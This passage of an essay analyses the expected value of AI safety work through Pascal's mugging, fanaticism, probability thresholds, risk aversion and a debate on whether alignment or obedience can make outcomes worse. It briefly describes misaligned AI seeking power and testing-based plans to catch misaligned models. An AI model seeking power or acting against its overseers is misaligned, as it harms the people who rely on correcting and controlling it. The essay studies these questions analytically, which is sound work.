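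He warned against adopting an assumption on the grounds that everyone is dead anyway if it is false. People who reason this way seldom stop at one assumption. Suppose a plan needs alignment to be easy, powerful AI to arrive late and companies to cooperate, and each has a probability of 0.3. If they are independent, all three hold with probability 0.027; if they are correlated, the probability could be higher or lower. If the plan adds one point of survival only when all three hold, its expected gain under independence is 0.027 points, about a fifteenth of the campaign's. Planners can easily miss how small the probability has become, because at each step they consider only the worlds in which their earlier assumptions hold.

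Yudkowsky also objected that these planners are hoping for one particular miracle. Things may well go better than expected in some way, but probably not in the way a given plan requires. Someone who has spent years preparing for an imagined world may be badly placed to use the good luck that does occur.

Long shots aren't necessarily a mistake. If the easy world has a probability of 0.3, a method with a 0.1 chance of working only in that world has the same expected value as one with a 0.03 chance of working in every world, since 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. But Yudkowsky's warning is a reason to prefer the method that could work in every world, because people are likely to overestimate the probability of the world they are hoping for.

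*Don't die with dignity* accepts the claims about doom and log odds for the sake of argument, but finds the attitude demotivating. In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. A player who needs an ace should play as if the next card will be one, provided they would lose with any other card whatever they do now, because their choice then matters only if the ace comes. AI safety work rarely meets this condition. If the breakthrough that one team needs never comes, somebody else's plan might still succeed, and how the team spent its time and money could affect whether it does.

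Pretending that the odds are good can also help people stay motivated. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* observes that people who think they have no decent chance of success often do nothing, instead of whatever has the best chance. They could change their psychology, which is hard, or their beliefs, or their goals. Assuming success is close to changing one's beliefs. To keep people motivated without misjudging the odds, Yudkowsky proposed changing the goal, so that a small improvement in humanity's chances counts as an achievement even if humanity probably dies.

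The odds of survival are the probability of survival divided by the probability of extinction, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance to about 67%, but raises a 1% chance only to about 2%. Since the log odds rise whenever the probability does, the option with the highest overall chance of survival also has the highest log odds. The two measures can rank options differently only if one calculates the log odds in each possible world and then averages them. Doubling the odds would then count equally in a nearly hopeless world and an evenly balanced one, though it saves humanity far more often in the second. Log odds make it easier for an optimist and a pessimist to agree on how much a project helps, but probabilities are the right measure for choosing between projects.

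In 2024 MIRI said that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research. The reasoning in the example above leads to the same priority for anyone who thinks that alignment is probably hard and that more time would help.

### Conditional and expected value in a 2025 debate

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, asked how much of the case for improving the future, rather than preventing extinction, depends on conditional value. He raised the question in March 2025 in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He suggested that people may favour improving the future because they think some worlds are doomed regardless of effort, and so concentrate on the others.

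Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker on the panel, answered that his case rested on expected value. He thought people could do a lot to make AI safer, and he spent most of his time on it. But he expected the future to fall so far short of the best possible one that improving it had a much higher expected value. Manheim asked whether the dispute was mainly about predictions. John replied that ethical theory mattered a lot too, though he also had a low opinion of what superintelligent descendants would choose to do with the stars.

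Elsewhere in the discussion, John gave an example with a 90% chance of extinction and a best future worth 1,000 times the default one. If the default future is worth 1, the world's expected value is 0.1. Preventing extinction raises it to 1. Securing the best future if humanity survives raises it to 100, because the chance of extinction reduces the value of that future to a tenth. John concluded that work to prevent extinction has to be 10 times as tractable to be the better choice. But the gains are 0.9 and 99.9, so on his numbers it has to be about 110 times as tractable. He seems to have compared a tenfold increase with a final value of 100, and so understated his case for improving the future.

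Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, called the figure of 1,000 arbitrary and asked why preventing extinction now would mean losing the better future forever. If later generations could secure most of that future, the advantage would mostly disappear. But the form of John's argument is sound, and MacAskill's model of surviving and flourishing has the same form.

John also gave what he called an underrated argument against working on alignment, which is that the problem is either easy or hopeless and nobody should work on it in either case. The work therefore matters only if the problem is of intermediate difficulty. This applies the rule for ignoring worlds correctly, as long as the alternative is doing nothing. But intermediate difficulty doesn't have to be likely for the work to be worthwhile. If its probability is only 0.1, and the work would then raise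 the chance of survival by five percentage points, the expected gain is 0.5 points, which is more than either option offers in the agenda-and-campaign example.

Christopher Clay, a forum user, objected to using conditional value at all. He argued that if AI safety is doomed to fail, it would be better to pay for global health programmes today. Manheim replied that people saved today wouldn't live long in the worlds where AI safety is doomed either, and added that a proper answer would need a worked example. Clay said the reply had changed his view.

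An example suggests that he conceded too much. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance of an unavoidable catastrophe in ten years. A donation to a health programme saves a child who will live 10 more years if the catastrophe comes and 60 if it doesn't, an average of 15 years. The same donation to AI safety adds *S* years of life if the catastrophe is avoidable and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.1*S*. Safety is the better choice if *S* is above 150. A donor who ignored the doomed worlds would choose safety whenever *S* was above 60. The doomed worlds make the health programme less valuable, as Manheim said, but they still affect the comparison, because in them the health donation adds 10 years of life and the safety donation adds none.

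### Plans for different amounts of time and political will

Sometimes a planner will learn more about the world before having to act. If the funder could find out whether alignment is easy, they would pay for the agenda in the easy world and the campaign in the hard one. The expected gain would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 points instead of 0.4. The funder is right to plan each half for only one world, because they won't carry it out in the other.

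In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its members don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but think they can slow it down until the world is ready. Hamamoto explains in *What Is AI 2040?* that the document also covers Plans B, C, D and S, and gives the group's odds.

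Plan A depends on a great deal of political will. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that it requires a deal that each of the two countries can verify. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the current race continues. According to the interview's summary, the case for delay is that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but the present course won't provide it. If that is right, a slowdown helps most in worlds where alignment is fairly hard but not hopeless.

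Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* sets out a plan for aligning early AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do) if there is much less time. Developers would concentrate on tests that catch a misaligned model, then correct the model and test it again, much as bumpers keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Anthropic hypothesises that, on short timelines, a few rounds of this are fairly likely to produce a model that shows no warning signs, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. If "fairly likely" means 0.7 and "very likely" means 0.9, the plan succeeds with probability 0.63 in the situation it is meant for. Anthropic says it isn't certain of the hypothesis, but the hypothesis has motivated major parts of its safety research.

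Even with a plan for each situation, one must decide how much to prepare for each. Suppose strong political will has a probability of 0.1, and preparing for it would raise the chance of survival by four percentage points if it came. Weak political will has a probability of 0.6, and preparing for it would add one point. The expected gains are 0.4 and 0.6 points, so preparing for weak political will should come first, even though it is the less attractive situation.

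People can also change political will, unlike the difficulty of alignment, and a published plan may help them do so. Suppose strong political will would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 40% to Greenblatt's figure of 7%. A campaign that raised the chance of such will from 10% to 12% would then reduce the overall risk by 0.66 percentage points. A planner who assumed strong political will, or its absence, would not count that gain.

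*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* objects to relying on any plan that depends on many conditions. It considers the safety plan that Google published in April 2025 the best from any leading AI company, but lists eight conditions for it and says that the plan fails if any one of them doesn't hold. The post recommends taking several actions that depend on different conditions. The conditions have to be really different, because actions that all need alignment to be easy will fail together if it is hard.

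## Is it rational to act on a very small chance of making the difference?

Every condition added to a safety programme lowers its chance of making the difference, so its supporters can keep its expected value up only by pointing to larger stakes. The standard programme has a 0.005 chance of making the difference. If its benefit also depended on three further conditions, each with a probability of 0.1, that chance would fall to 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000. Its expected value would stay the same if success were worth a thousand times as much. The calculation doesn't limit how many times supporters can trade probability for value in this way.

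### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, illustrates where maximizing expected value can lead. A mugger who has forgotten his gun claims to have magical powers and promises Blaise Pascal extra days of happy life in return for his wallet. Pascal values every happy day equally, however many he already has, and the money in his wallet is worth one such day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has the powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger therefore promises 1,000 quadrillion days (10¹⁸), which makes the expected gain 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

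Nothing in Bostrom's story is infinite, so doubts about infinite value don't help Pascal. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) replies that Pascal should believe the mugger less as the promised reward grows. Pascal reasons this way about money earlier in the story, when he gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning with 100 livres but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. If every tenfold increase in the promise makes it at least ten times less credible, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. But Pascal's confidence would have to keep falling that fast however large the promise became, and it isn't obvious why it should. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for his own mistakes about expected utilities when he plans for future muggings.

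Unlike in Pascal's mugging, the evidence for large stakes in AI safety doesn't come from someone who wants Pascal's money, but the problem remains. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic probabilities that everyday actions could affect it. Baumann's reply partly carries over, since higher estimates of the value of survival depend on more conditions, such as an early end to the time of perils, and so should seem less likely. However, their probability needn't fall in proportion to their size.

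### Three ways out, each with a cost

Pascal could refuse, but any general rule that lets him refuse has drawbacks, as Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). In their example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then offers to swap that for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a tenth of one per cent, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but works with a probability below 10⁻²¹, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

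There are three possible responses:

- *Take every swap.* This is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call "recklessness". However good a sure thing is, and however tiny a probability is, some finite payoff at that probability is better.
- *Refuse a swap somewhere.* Beckstead and Thomas call this "timidity". At some point no payoff, however large, can make up for a slightly lower probability.
- *Give up transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each ticket can then be better than the one before although the last is no better than the first.

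If a large enough increase in payoff always more than makes up for a slight fall in probability, then a finite series of such trades leads from a certain payoff to a larger one with any positive probability, however small. Each prospect in the series is better than the one before it, so by transitivity the last is better than the first. This conclusion is known as fanaticism.

Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism whenever the value of outcomes has no upper limit, because a gamble with any probability *p* of success beats a sure thing if its payoff is more than 1/*p* times as valuable. If value, or the utility that a person assigns to it, has an upper limit, no payoff can make up for a low enough probability. But an upper limit is hard to defend when the payoff is a number of lives, because saving one more person seems to matter as much after a million rescues as after ten.

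Refusing to swap a small fall in probability for a much larger benefit also conflicts with some very plausible judgements. Suppose a raffle has a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 people. Someone who refuses such swaps might deny that a 0.099 chance of saving a vast number is any better. Now suppose the raffle is changed so that a win saves 10,000 people in 99 cases out of 100 and 999 people in the remaining case. That is surely an improvement, since at worst a win saves one fewer person. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, and further changes follow the same pattern. After 1,000 changes, a win saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people in 99 cases out of 100 and nobody in the remaining case, which amounts to a 0.099 chance of saving a vast number. Anyone who denies that this is better than the original raffle must deny that one of the changes is an improvement or give up transitivity.

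Another problem with an upper limit on the world's value is that what happens far away can affect what one should do here. If wonderful lives in remote galaxies have already brought the world's value close to the limit, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible, as most people would.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

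*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) accepts the first response. Wilkinson's main case is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may fill the universe in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Expected value favours the research however small the chance is, and Wilkinson thinks we should accept this.

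Wilkinson's arguments don't assume expected value theory. One starts from the idea that multiplying all the values at stake by the same number shouldn't change which of two gambles is better. If saving one person for certain is better than a 0.9 chance of saving two, then saving 100 for certain is better than a 0.9 chance of saving 200. He shows that anyone who accepts this but rejects fanaticism must treat some nearly equal probabilities very differently. For some pair of probabilities, as close together as one likes, no amount of value at the lower probability is better than even a tiny amount at the higher one.

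His last argument is aimed at someone who denies that a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous gain is better than saving one life for certain. The total value of the world includes how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, which nobody can now change and about which we know little. If our uncertainty about that value is spread widely enough, saving the one life hardly affects the chance that the total will reach any particular level. The long shot affects that chance more, and in suitable cases it gives at least as good a chance as the sure life of reaching every level, and a better chance of reaching some.

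An option with that property *stochastically dominates* the other, and nearly everyone agrees that a dominating option is better. So this person must prefer the long shot. Yet they know that if they spent years on archaeology and found out exactly how well life had gone in the Indus Valley, they would no longer prefer the long shot, whatever they learned. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

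But fanatics have a similar problem. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. Suppose a fanatic owns one of two tickets for separate gambles of this kind. Whatever their ticket pays, they will wish they had the other, unplayed ticket instead. They know this in advance, but can't conclude that the other ticket is better now, because the two are alike. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical view, not just expected value theory, implies that some gambles are better than each of their own possible results, unless it drops some other very plausible principle. Fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good.

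Wilkinson shows that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome implications, but not that they are worse than those of accepting it. He also argues that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities, since people in experiments have refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This is good evidence that people neglect risks of about 1%, and so a good reason not to dismiss a programme with a 0.005 chance of making the difference. It is much weaker evidence that we are wrong to ignore a chance of 10⁻¹⁶.

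### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A simpler proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it.

As Wilkinson reports it, Smith argues that people make decisions with limited time and can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any rule for them must tolerate small errors. One such rule lets us ignore outcomes with probability zero, so it must also let us ignore outcomes whose probability is below some small margin. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too, so we could ignore anything below twice the margin, then three times, and eventually everything. He also notes that Smith prefers a version in which the margin varies from case to case. When a gamble has finitely many outcomes, Smith sets the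 margin below the probability of the least likely one, and that version doesn't rule out fanaticism.

Monton argues that nobody lives long enough for a one-in-a-quadrillion bet to pay off, so the common defence of expected value, that gains and losses average out over many decisions, gives an individual no reason to take it. Wilkinson accepts that this is a good point about someone's own welfare. But he answers that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and that a policy of maximising expected value is a good one for all of them together. Zhao argues similarly in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want us to maximise expected value consistently over a long series of decisions.

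Averaging works less well for existential catastrophes, because humanity can go extinct only once and many safety programmes depend on the same conditions. If a thousand programmes all depend on one condition that has a 0.1 probability of being met, there is a 0.9 chance that none of them will make a difference, and adding more programmes would not change that.

The rule of ignoring small probabilities is also difficult to state, because any outcome becomes improbable if described in enough detail. Suppose the catastrophe in the standard example could come on any of 1,000 equally likely days. The programme's chance of averting it on one particular day is 0.000005. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the rule gives the programme no value if each day is treated as a separate outcome, even though the programme passes the threshold when the days are combined.

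Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at each end, up to the threshold probability, except to break ties. Even this improved rule has odd results near the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. And if the threshold is 0.00001, the rule still allows enormous sacrifices for a chance of 0.000011, which is hardly less reckless than making them for a chance of 0.00001. Making the threshold vague might soften these results, but a vague rule gives little guidance on chances near the threshold.

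A more modest proposal is to round small probabilities down to zero because the estimates are bad, not because small probabilities don't matter. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that we sometimes have good reason to do this. The argument justifies less rounding down than a general threshold would, because it depends on the quality of the evidence in each case.

### Whose chance has to be large enough?

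Suppose 1,000 researchers work on the standard programme, and everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100,000. The programme's chance of making the difference is 0.005, which is 500 times the threshold. The average share per researcher is 0.005/1,000 = 0.000005, or half the threshold. Under this rule, a funder deciding whether to pay for the whole programme should count its benefit, but each researcher deciding whether to join should treat their own contribution as worthless. If all the researchers do so, nobody joins and the programme doesn't happen, even though everyone agrees it is worth having.

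Three friends who decide together whether to join have a combined share of 0.000015, which is above the threshold, though each friend's share alone is below it. It is hard to see why deciding together should give their work value it would otherwise lack. One could also divide a single researcher's career into months, or the funder's grant into dollars, until every part fell below the threshold. Applying the rule therefore requires choosing which unit of decision to compare with the threshold, and neither the person, the team nor the grant is an obvious choice.

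The problem arises because the researchers apply the threshold to the difference that each of them makes. They could instead apply it to the probability of each outcome for the world. Without the programme, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and one researcher reduces it to 9.9995%. Both probabilities are large enough to count, so the small reduction counts too. Discounting in this way can still lower the stakes. For example, if humanity has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting a million centuries, *V* should exclude such a long future. More probable futures then have to justify the work, and they may be enough. Petra Kosonen argues, according to a summary of her *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, that concern for the far future can survive the discounting of small probabilities.

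### Two kinds of risk aversion

Some people avoid projects that are unlikely to succeed because they dislike risk, rather than because they ignore small probabilities. They may dislike risk in what happens to the world or in what they achieve themselves, and these two attitudes lead to opposite conclusions about safety work.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of risk aversion called risk-weighted expected utility. For an option with one good and one bad possible outcome, her rule is

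U(bad) + *r*(*p*) × [U(good) − U(bad)]

where *p* is the probability of the good outcome and *r* is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) is just *p*, the rule gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², so that an even chance of the good outcome gets a weight of only 0.25.

Consider first a person who is cautious about the world. The programme raises the probability that humanity avoids catastrophe from 0.900 to 0.905. If catastrophe has a utility of 0 and safety has a utility of *V*, the programme adds

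(0.905² − 0.900²) × *V* = 0.009*V*

This is nearly twice its ordinary expected value of 0.005*V*. Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome for the world should therefore pay more for safety work than someone who is neutral about risk.

A person could apply the same rule to what they themselves achieve. The programme has a 0.995 probability of making no difference and a 0.005 probability of gaining *V*. Under the rule, the gain gets a weight of 0.005² = 0.000025, so the programme is worth 0.000025*V*, a two-hundredth of its expected value. This person would prefer to achieve 0.0001*V* for certain.

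| Weight given to *V* | Whole programme | One researcher's average share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected value | 0.005 | 0.000005 |
| Aversion to bad outcomes for the world | 0.009 | 0.000009 |
| Aversion to making no difference | 0.000025 | 0.000000000025 |

In the first two rows, the contributions of 1,000 researchers add up to the value of the programme. In the last row, they add up to only a thousandth of it, so the grouping problem returns.

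The increase from 0.005 to 0.009 depends on humanity being fairly safe already. If the programme raised the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.105, its weight would be 0.105² − 0.1², or about 0.001. With this function, caution about the world favours safety work only if the chance of survival is above about one half. A pessimist who is cautious in this way may prefer benefits that arrive whether or not humanity survives.

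Buchak's rule doesn't protect Pascal from the mugger either. Squaring Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ gives 10⁻³², but the mugger can make up for this by promising 10³⁴ happy days instead of 10¹⁸. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the rule, like ordinary expected utility, avoids fanaticism only if utility has an upper limit.

### The wish to make a difference

People who avoid long shots in charity often say that they don't want their efforts to be wasted. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, understood as wanting the world to be better. In their view, someone can be benevolent and ask how to make the most difference, as long as they maximise the expected difference, but the two conflict when that person is averse to risk in the difference they make.

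One of their examples uses a fair coin toss. If the agent does nothing, the world will have a value of 10 on heads and 0 on tails.

| | Value of world, heads | Value of world, tails | Difference made, heads | Difference made, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Option A leads to a world worth either 10 or 20, with equal probability, and option B to a world worth either 10 or 21, also with equal probability. B is therefore better for the world, and a person could reject it only by caring about something other than how good the world is. But A is certain to make a difference of 10, while B has an even chance of making none. Someone who weights each difference by the square of its probability values B at 0.25 × 21 = 5.25 and A at 10, and so chooses A.

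The attitude can also lead people who share a goal to a worse result. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors, Rio and Renzo, who can each choose a safe or a risky project. The safe one saves two lives for certain but also does some harm, which I will count as half a life. The risky one saves either four lives or none, and if both donors choose it, exactly one will succeed. Two risky projects therefore save four lives for certain, compared with the equivalent of three for two safe ones. But each donor gives the risky project a weight of 0.25 × 4 = 1 and the safe one a weight of 1.5, so both choose the safe one.

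Research has a similar structure when different teams try different methods. Suppose one of 100 methods will solve a problem worth *V*, and nobody knows which. If 100 teams each try a different method, one is certain to succeed, though each team has only a 1 in 100 chance of solving the problem. Each team could instead do a dull project that is certain to achieve 0.001*V*. Teams that square the probability of success value their own method at 0.0001*V*, so they choose the dull project. Together they achieve 0.1*V*, when they could have achieved *V* by trying all 100 methods.

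If the teams were averse to risk in what they achieve *together*, they would try all 100 methods. Greaves and colleagues doubt that a group of only these teams is wide enough. To avoid these failures in general, the group would have to include everybody, and caring about what everybody achieves is close to ordinary concern for the world.

Wanting to make a difference oneself can still be reasonable. Greaves and colleagues don't claim that it is always wrong, only that it isn't pure benevolence. A person may reasonably want a meaningful life, and may find more meaning in helping people they can meet than in a 1 in 200,000 share of averting a catastrophe. Wilkinson, too, finds it at least somewhat plausible that people should care how much good they actually do, rather than whether they follow a policy that is sensible for everyone together. *On expected utility, part 1* notes that focusing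 on unlikely events with high stakes can be emotionally hard. A researcher who gives up after two years because the work seems to achieve nothing may do less good than one who chose a surer project.

These reasons concern the person's own life, and they carry more weight when someone is choosing a career than when they are spending other people's money. A foundation or a government has little justification for putting its own sense of achievement ahead of the people it is supposed to help. Even an individual can take the wish to make a difference too far. Greaves and colleagues describe a man who hopes that a landslide is severe so that he can save more people. A safety researcher who hoped that AI would prove dangerous so that their research would matter would be making the same mistake.

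### Which safety arguments depend on tiny probabilities?

The calculations so far in the case for safety work involve chances of very different sizes.

| Case | Chance of making the difference |
|---|---|
| The standard programme | 1 in 200 |
| The US government package against three kinds of catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 |
| The AI part of that package, at break-even | 1 in 65,000 |
| One of the standard programme's 1,000 researchers | 1 in 200,000 |
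| A $1 billion programme at break-even, if survival is worth 1,000 centuries | 1 in 80 million |
| A cut in extinction risk of a millionth of a percentage point | 1 in 100 million |
| Pascal's mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

The first two cases don't raise the problem of fanaticism, so someone who rejects fanaticism can still accept them. Under a rule that ignored a 1 in 200 chance of death, people would accept risks that almost everyone pays to avoid. These cases also don't need astronomical stakes, because the value of saving people already alive can be enough to justify the work. The same is true of Jones's model, in which spending at the baseline cuts the risk of extinction by about a third of a percentage point.

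The researcher's case looks more doubtful only because the calculation divides a substantial chance among many people. Similarly, a single vote very rarely decides an election, yet many people think the effect on millions of citizens can justify voting. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such causes to voting for this reason. The comparison holds when the whole group has a good chance of success and each member adds a fair share of it. If the 1,000 researchers together had only a one-in-a-billion chance, the size of the group would not strengthen the case. The researcher doesn't need enormous stakes either, since a 0.000005 chance of saving 8 billion people saves 40,000 lives on average.

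The break-even figures of 1 in 80 million and 1 in 100 million are different. If a programme's chance really is that small, the case for it depends on giving tiny probabilities their full weight and, usually, on a very long future as well. A more extreme example comes from Greaves and colleagues, who describe a donor whose $1,000 has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing extinction. This is where the disagreement between Wilkinson and the defenders of thresholds matters. Evidence is also scarcest here, and a small error in the estimate can be larger than the estimate itself. (What to do when the probabilities are unknown is a separate question.)

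Beckstead and Thomas argue that a funder who is unsure about fanaticism can't compromise by giving it, say, a 10% chance of being correct and then maximising expected utility across the rival theories, which is the usual way to handle uncertainty about value. Any confidence in fanaticism makes such a funder a fanatic, because a large enough payoff outweighs low confidence in the theory just as it outweighs a low probability. A funder could avoid this by deciding separately how much of a budget may go to work that depends on tiny probabilities, and judging the rest by chances that fanatics and their critics agree should count.

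## Can safety work do harm when the other conditions fail?

Some safety work makes things worse when another condition fails. A technique that makes AI follow instructions will also make it follow a dictator's instructions, and a safeguard that removes half of a danger may lead a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. In such cases, the assumption that failure leaves the world no worse is false, so a small chance of success no longer guarantees a positive expected benefit.

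Suppose the work gains *G* if some other condition holds, which has probability *p*, and loses *L* if it doesn't. Its expected benefit is positive only if

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which is 0.1 if the possible gain is nine times the possible loss and 0.5 if they are equal. A cost of *C* raises the break-even probability to (*L* + *C*)/(*G* + *L*).

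A small risk of harm can outweigh the benefit of safety work when most worlds would be safe without it. The programme in the standard example would do more harm than good if it caused a catastrophe in more than 1 in 180 of those worlds.

### Obedient AI and limits on its operator

Suppose the value of the future depends on whether AI obeys its operator and whether laws and institutions limit the operator's power. The numbers in this table are made up.

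| | Limits on the operator | No limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI obeys its operator | 100 | 20 |
| AI doesn't obey | 45 | 40 |

The best future requires an obedient AI. But obedience adds 55 to the value of the outcome only if there are limits on the AI's operator. Without limits it subtracts 20, because an obedient AI would let the operator dominate everyone else. Obedience therefore raises the expected value only if the probability of limits is above 20/(55 + 20), or about 0.27. If the probability is 0.1, the expected value is 28 with obedience and 40.5 without it. If the probability is 0.5, the expected value is 60 with obedience and 42.5 without it.

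Limits are worth having in either case, since they add 80 with obedience and 5 without it. Obedience is worth having only if limits are likely enough. This is an example of the theory of second best in economics.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misalignment and misuse are both real dangers. An AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, but has goals its designers didn't intend, would have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. If the AI did what its operators wanted, it could give them more power than any technology gives people today. They couldn't reliably use it to gain that power if they didn't control it.

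Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the trade-off between alignment and misuse risk depends on the circumstances and is not an inescapable dilemma. They think some alignment methods could in principle avoid raising the risk of misuse, but many current ones probably do raise it. They therefore consider good governance essential, which amounts to working on limits for AI systems as well as their obedience.

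The case against obedience depends mostly on the bottom row of the table. Let *n* be the value of a future with neither obedience nor limits, and assume that limits without obedience are worth 5 more. The break-even probability is then (*n* − 20)/75, which is 0.53 if *n* is 60 and 0.13 if *n* is 30. If *n* is 20 or less, obedience is worth securing however unlikely the limits are. This applies to anyone who expects disobedient AI to kill everyone, since they should set *n* near zero.

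The philosopher Inchul Yum argues that progress on alignment will probably make the world less safe, because it makes AI easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that Yum's list of good and bad outcomes leaves out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which is the main thing alignment is meant to prevent. The list also includes harms, such as wider surveillance, that will probably come whether or not anyone solves alignment. Yum considers misalignment often harmless, but his examples are of simple systems, such as a translation program that garbles a name. They are weak evidence of how harmful misalignment would be in a highly capable AI with goals of its own.

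### "A Climb to Armageddon"

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (2024), subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, that safety work can do harm by succeeding for a while. They compare AI to a climber who is bound to fall. Chalk would improve her grip, but only so that she falls from further up. Their argument, which Cappelen and colleagues published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, has four premises:

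1. AI is certain to cause a serious accident eventually. (They suggest counting accidents that kill at least 10,000 people.)
2. A higher expected level of AI power at the first accident means a worse expected future.
3. Safety work raises that expected level of power, because it postpones the accident.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't do safety work. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. They exempt ordinary precautions from the argument, such as aircraft maintenance checks, which don't obviously make a later accident more harmful.

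A simple model helps show which premise matters most. In this model, AI's power grows by one unit a year, and an accident does damage equal to AI's power at the time. The table gives the expected damage for different levels of safety.

| Chance of an accident each year | First accident only, danger never ends | First accident only, danger ends after ten years | All accidents over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
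| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 27.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.4 | 11.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The first column of results reproduces the argument. Reducing the yearly chance of an accident from 0.2 to 0.1 delays the first accident from the fifth year to the tenth, on average, which doubles the damage. If the danger ends after ten years, an accident is no longer certain, and the argument holds only for weak safety measures. Reducing the yearly chance from 0.5 to 0.2 still does harm, but reducing it to 0.01 prevents most of the damage.

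The last column also counts later accidents, on the assumption that AI keeps growing more powerful after each one. Safety work still makes the first accident worse, but it also makes accidents rarer, so more safety is always better. The argument therefore depends most on the second premise. How powerful AI is at its first accident can determine how bad the future is if that accident stops further development, but not if developers carry on as before.

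Cappelen and colleagues discuss three replies, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. Optimists deny that an accident is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard relies at some point on fallible people or equipment, and that the last steps towards perfect safety are the hardest, while causing destruction takes no precision. AI might help with safety too, but danger would sometimes get ahead even if the two stayed level on average.

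These are good reasons to expect an accident, but not to be certain of one. If the yearly chance starts at 0.1 and halves every year, the chance that an accident ever happens is only about 0.19. If the yearly chance can't fall below 0.001, an accident will happen eventually, but it could take about a thousand years on average. AI development may have stopped or changed completely by then.

Mitigation means limiting the damage an accident does. Cappelen and colleagues object that it relies on the same fallible people, and that repairing damage is harder than causing it. It might also make the date of the first accident less predictable, which raises expected damage if damage grows faster and faster over time. If damage equals the square of the year, an accident in year 5 does 25 units of damage, while an accident equally likely to happen in year 1 or year 9 does 41 on average. But mitigation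 that also halved the damage would reduce that average to 20.5. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a measure that both prevents and softens accidents could be very worthwhile.

Holists accept that safety work makes the first accident worse, but they judge the work by all its consequences. They might say that people learn more from a worse accident, or that AI's benefits outweigh even a final disaster. They can also argue that if three disasters of increasing size are coming and only the smallest can be prevented, it is right to prevent that one, even though the first disaster to happen will then be bigger. Holism challenges the second premise rather than the third, where Cappelen and colleagues place it, because holists agree that safety work makes AI more powerful by the time of its first accident.

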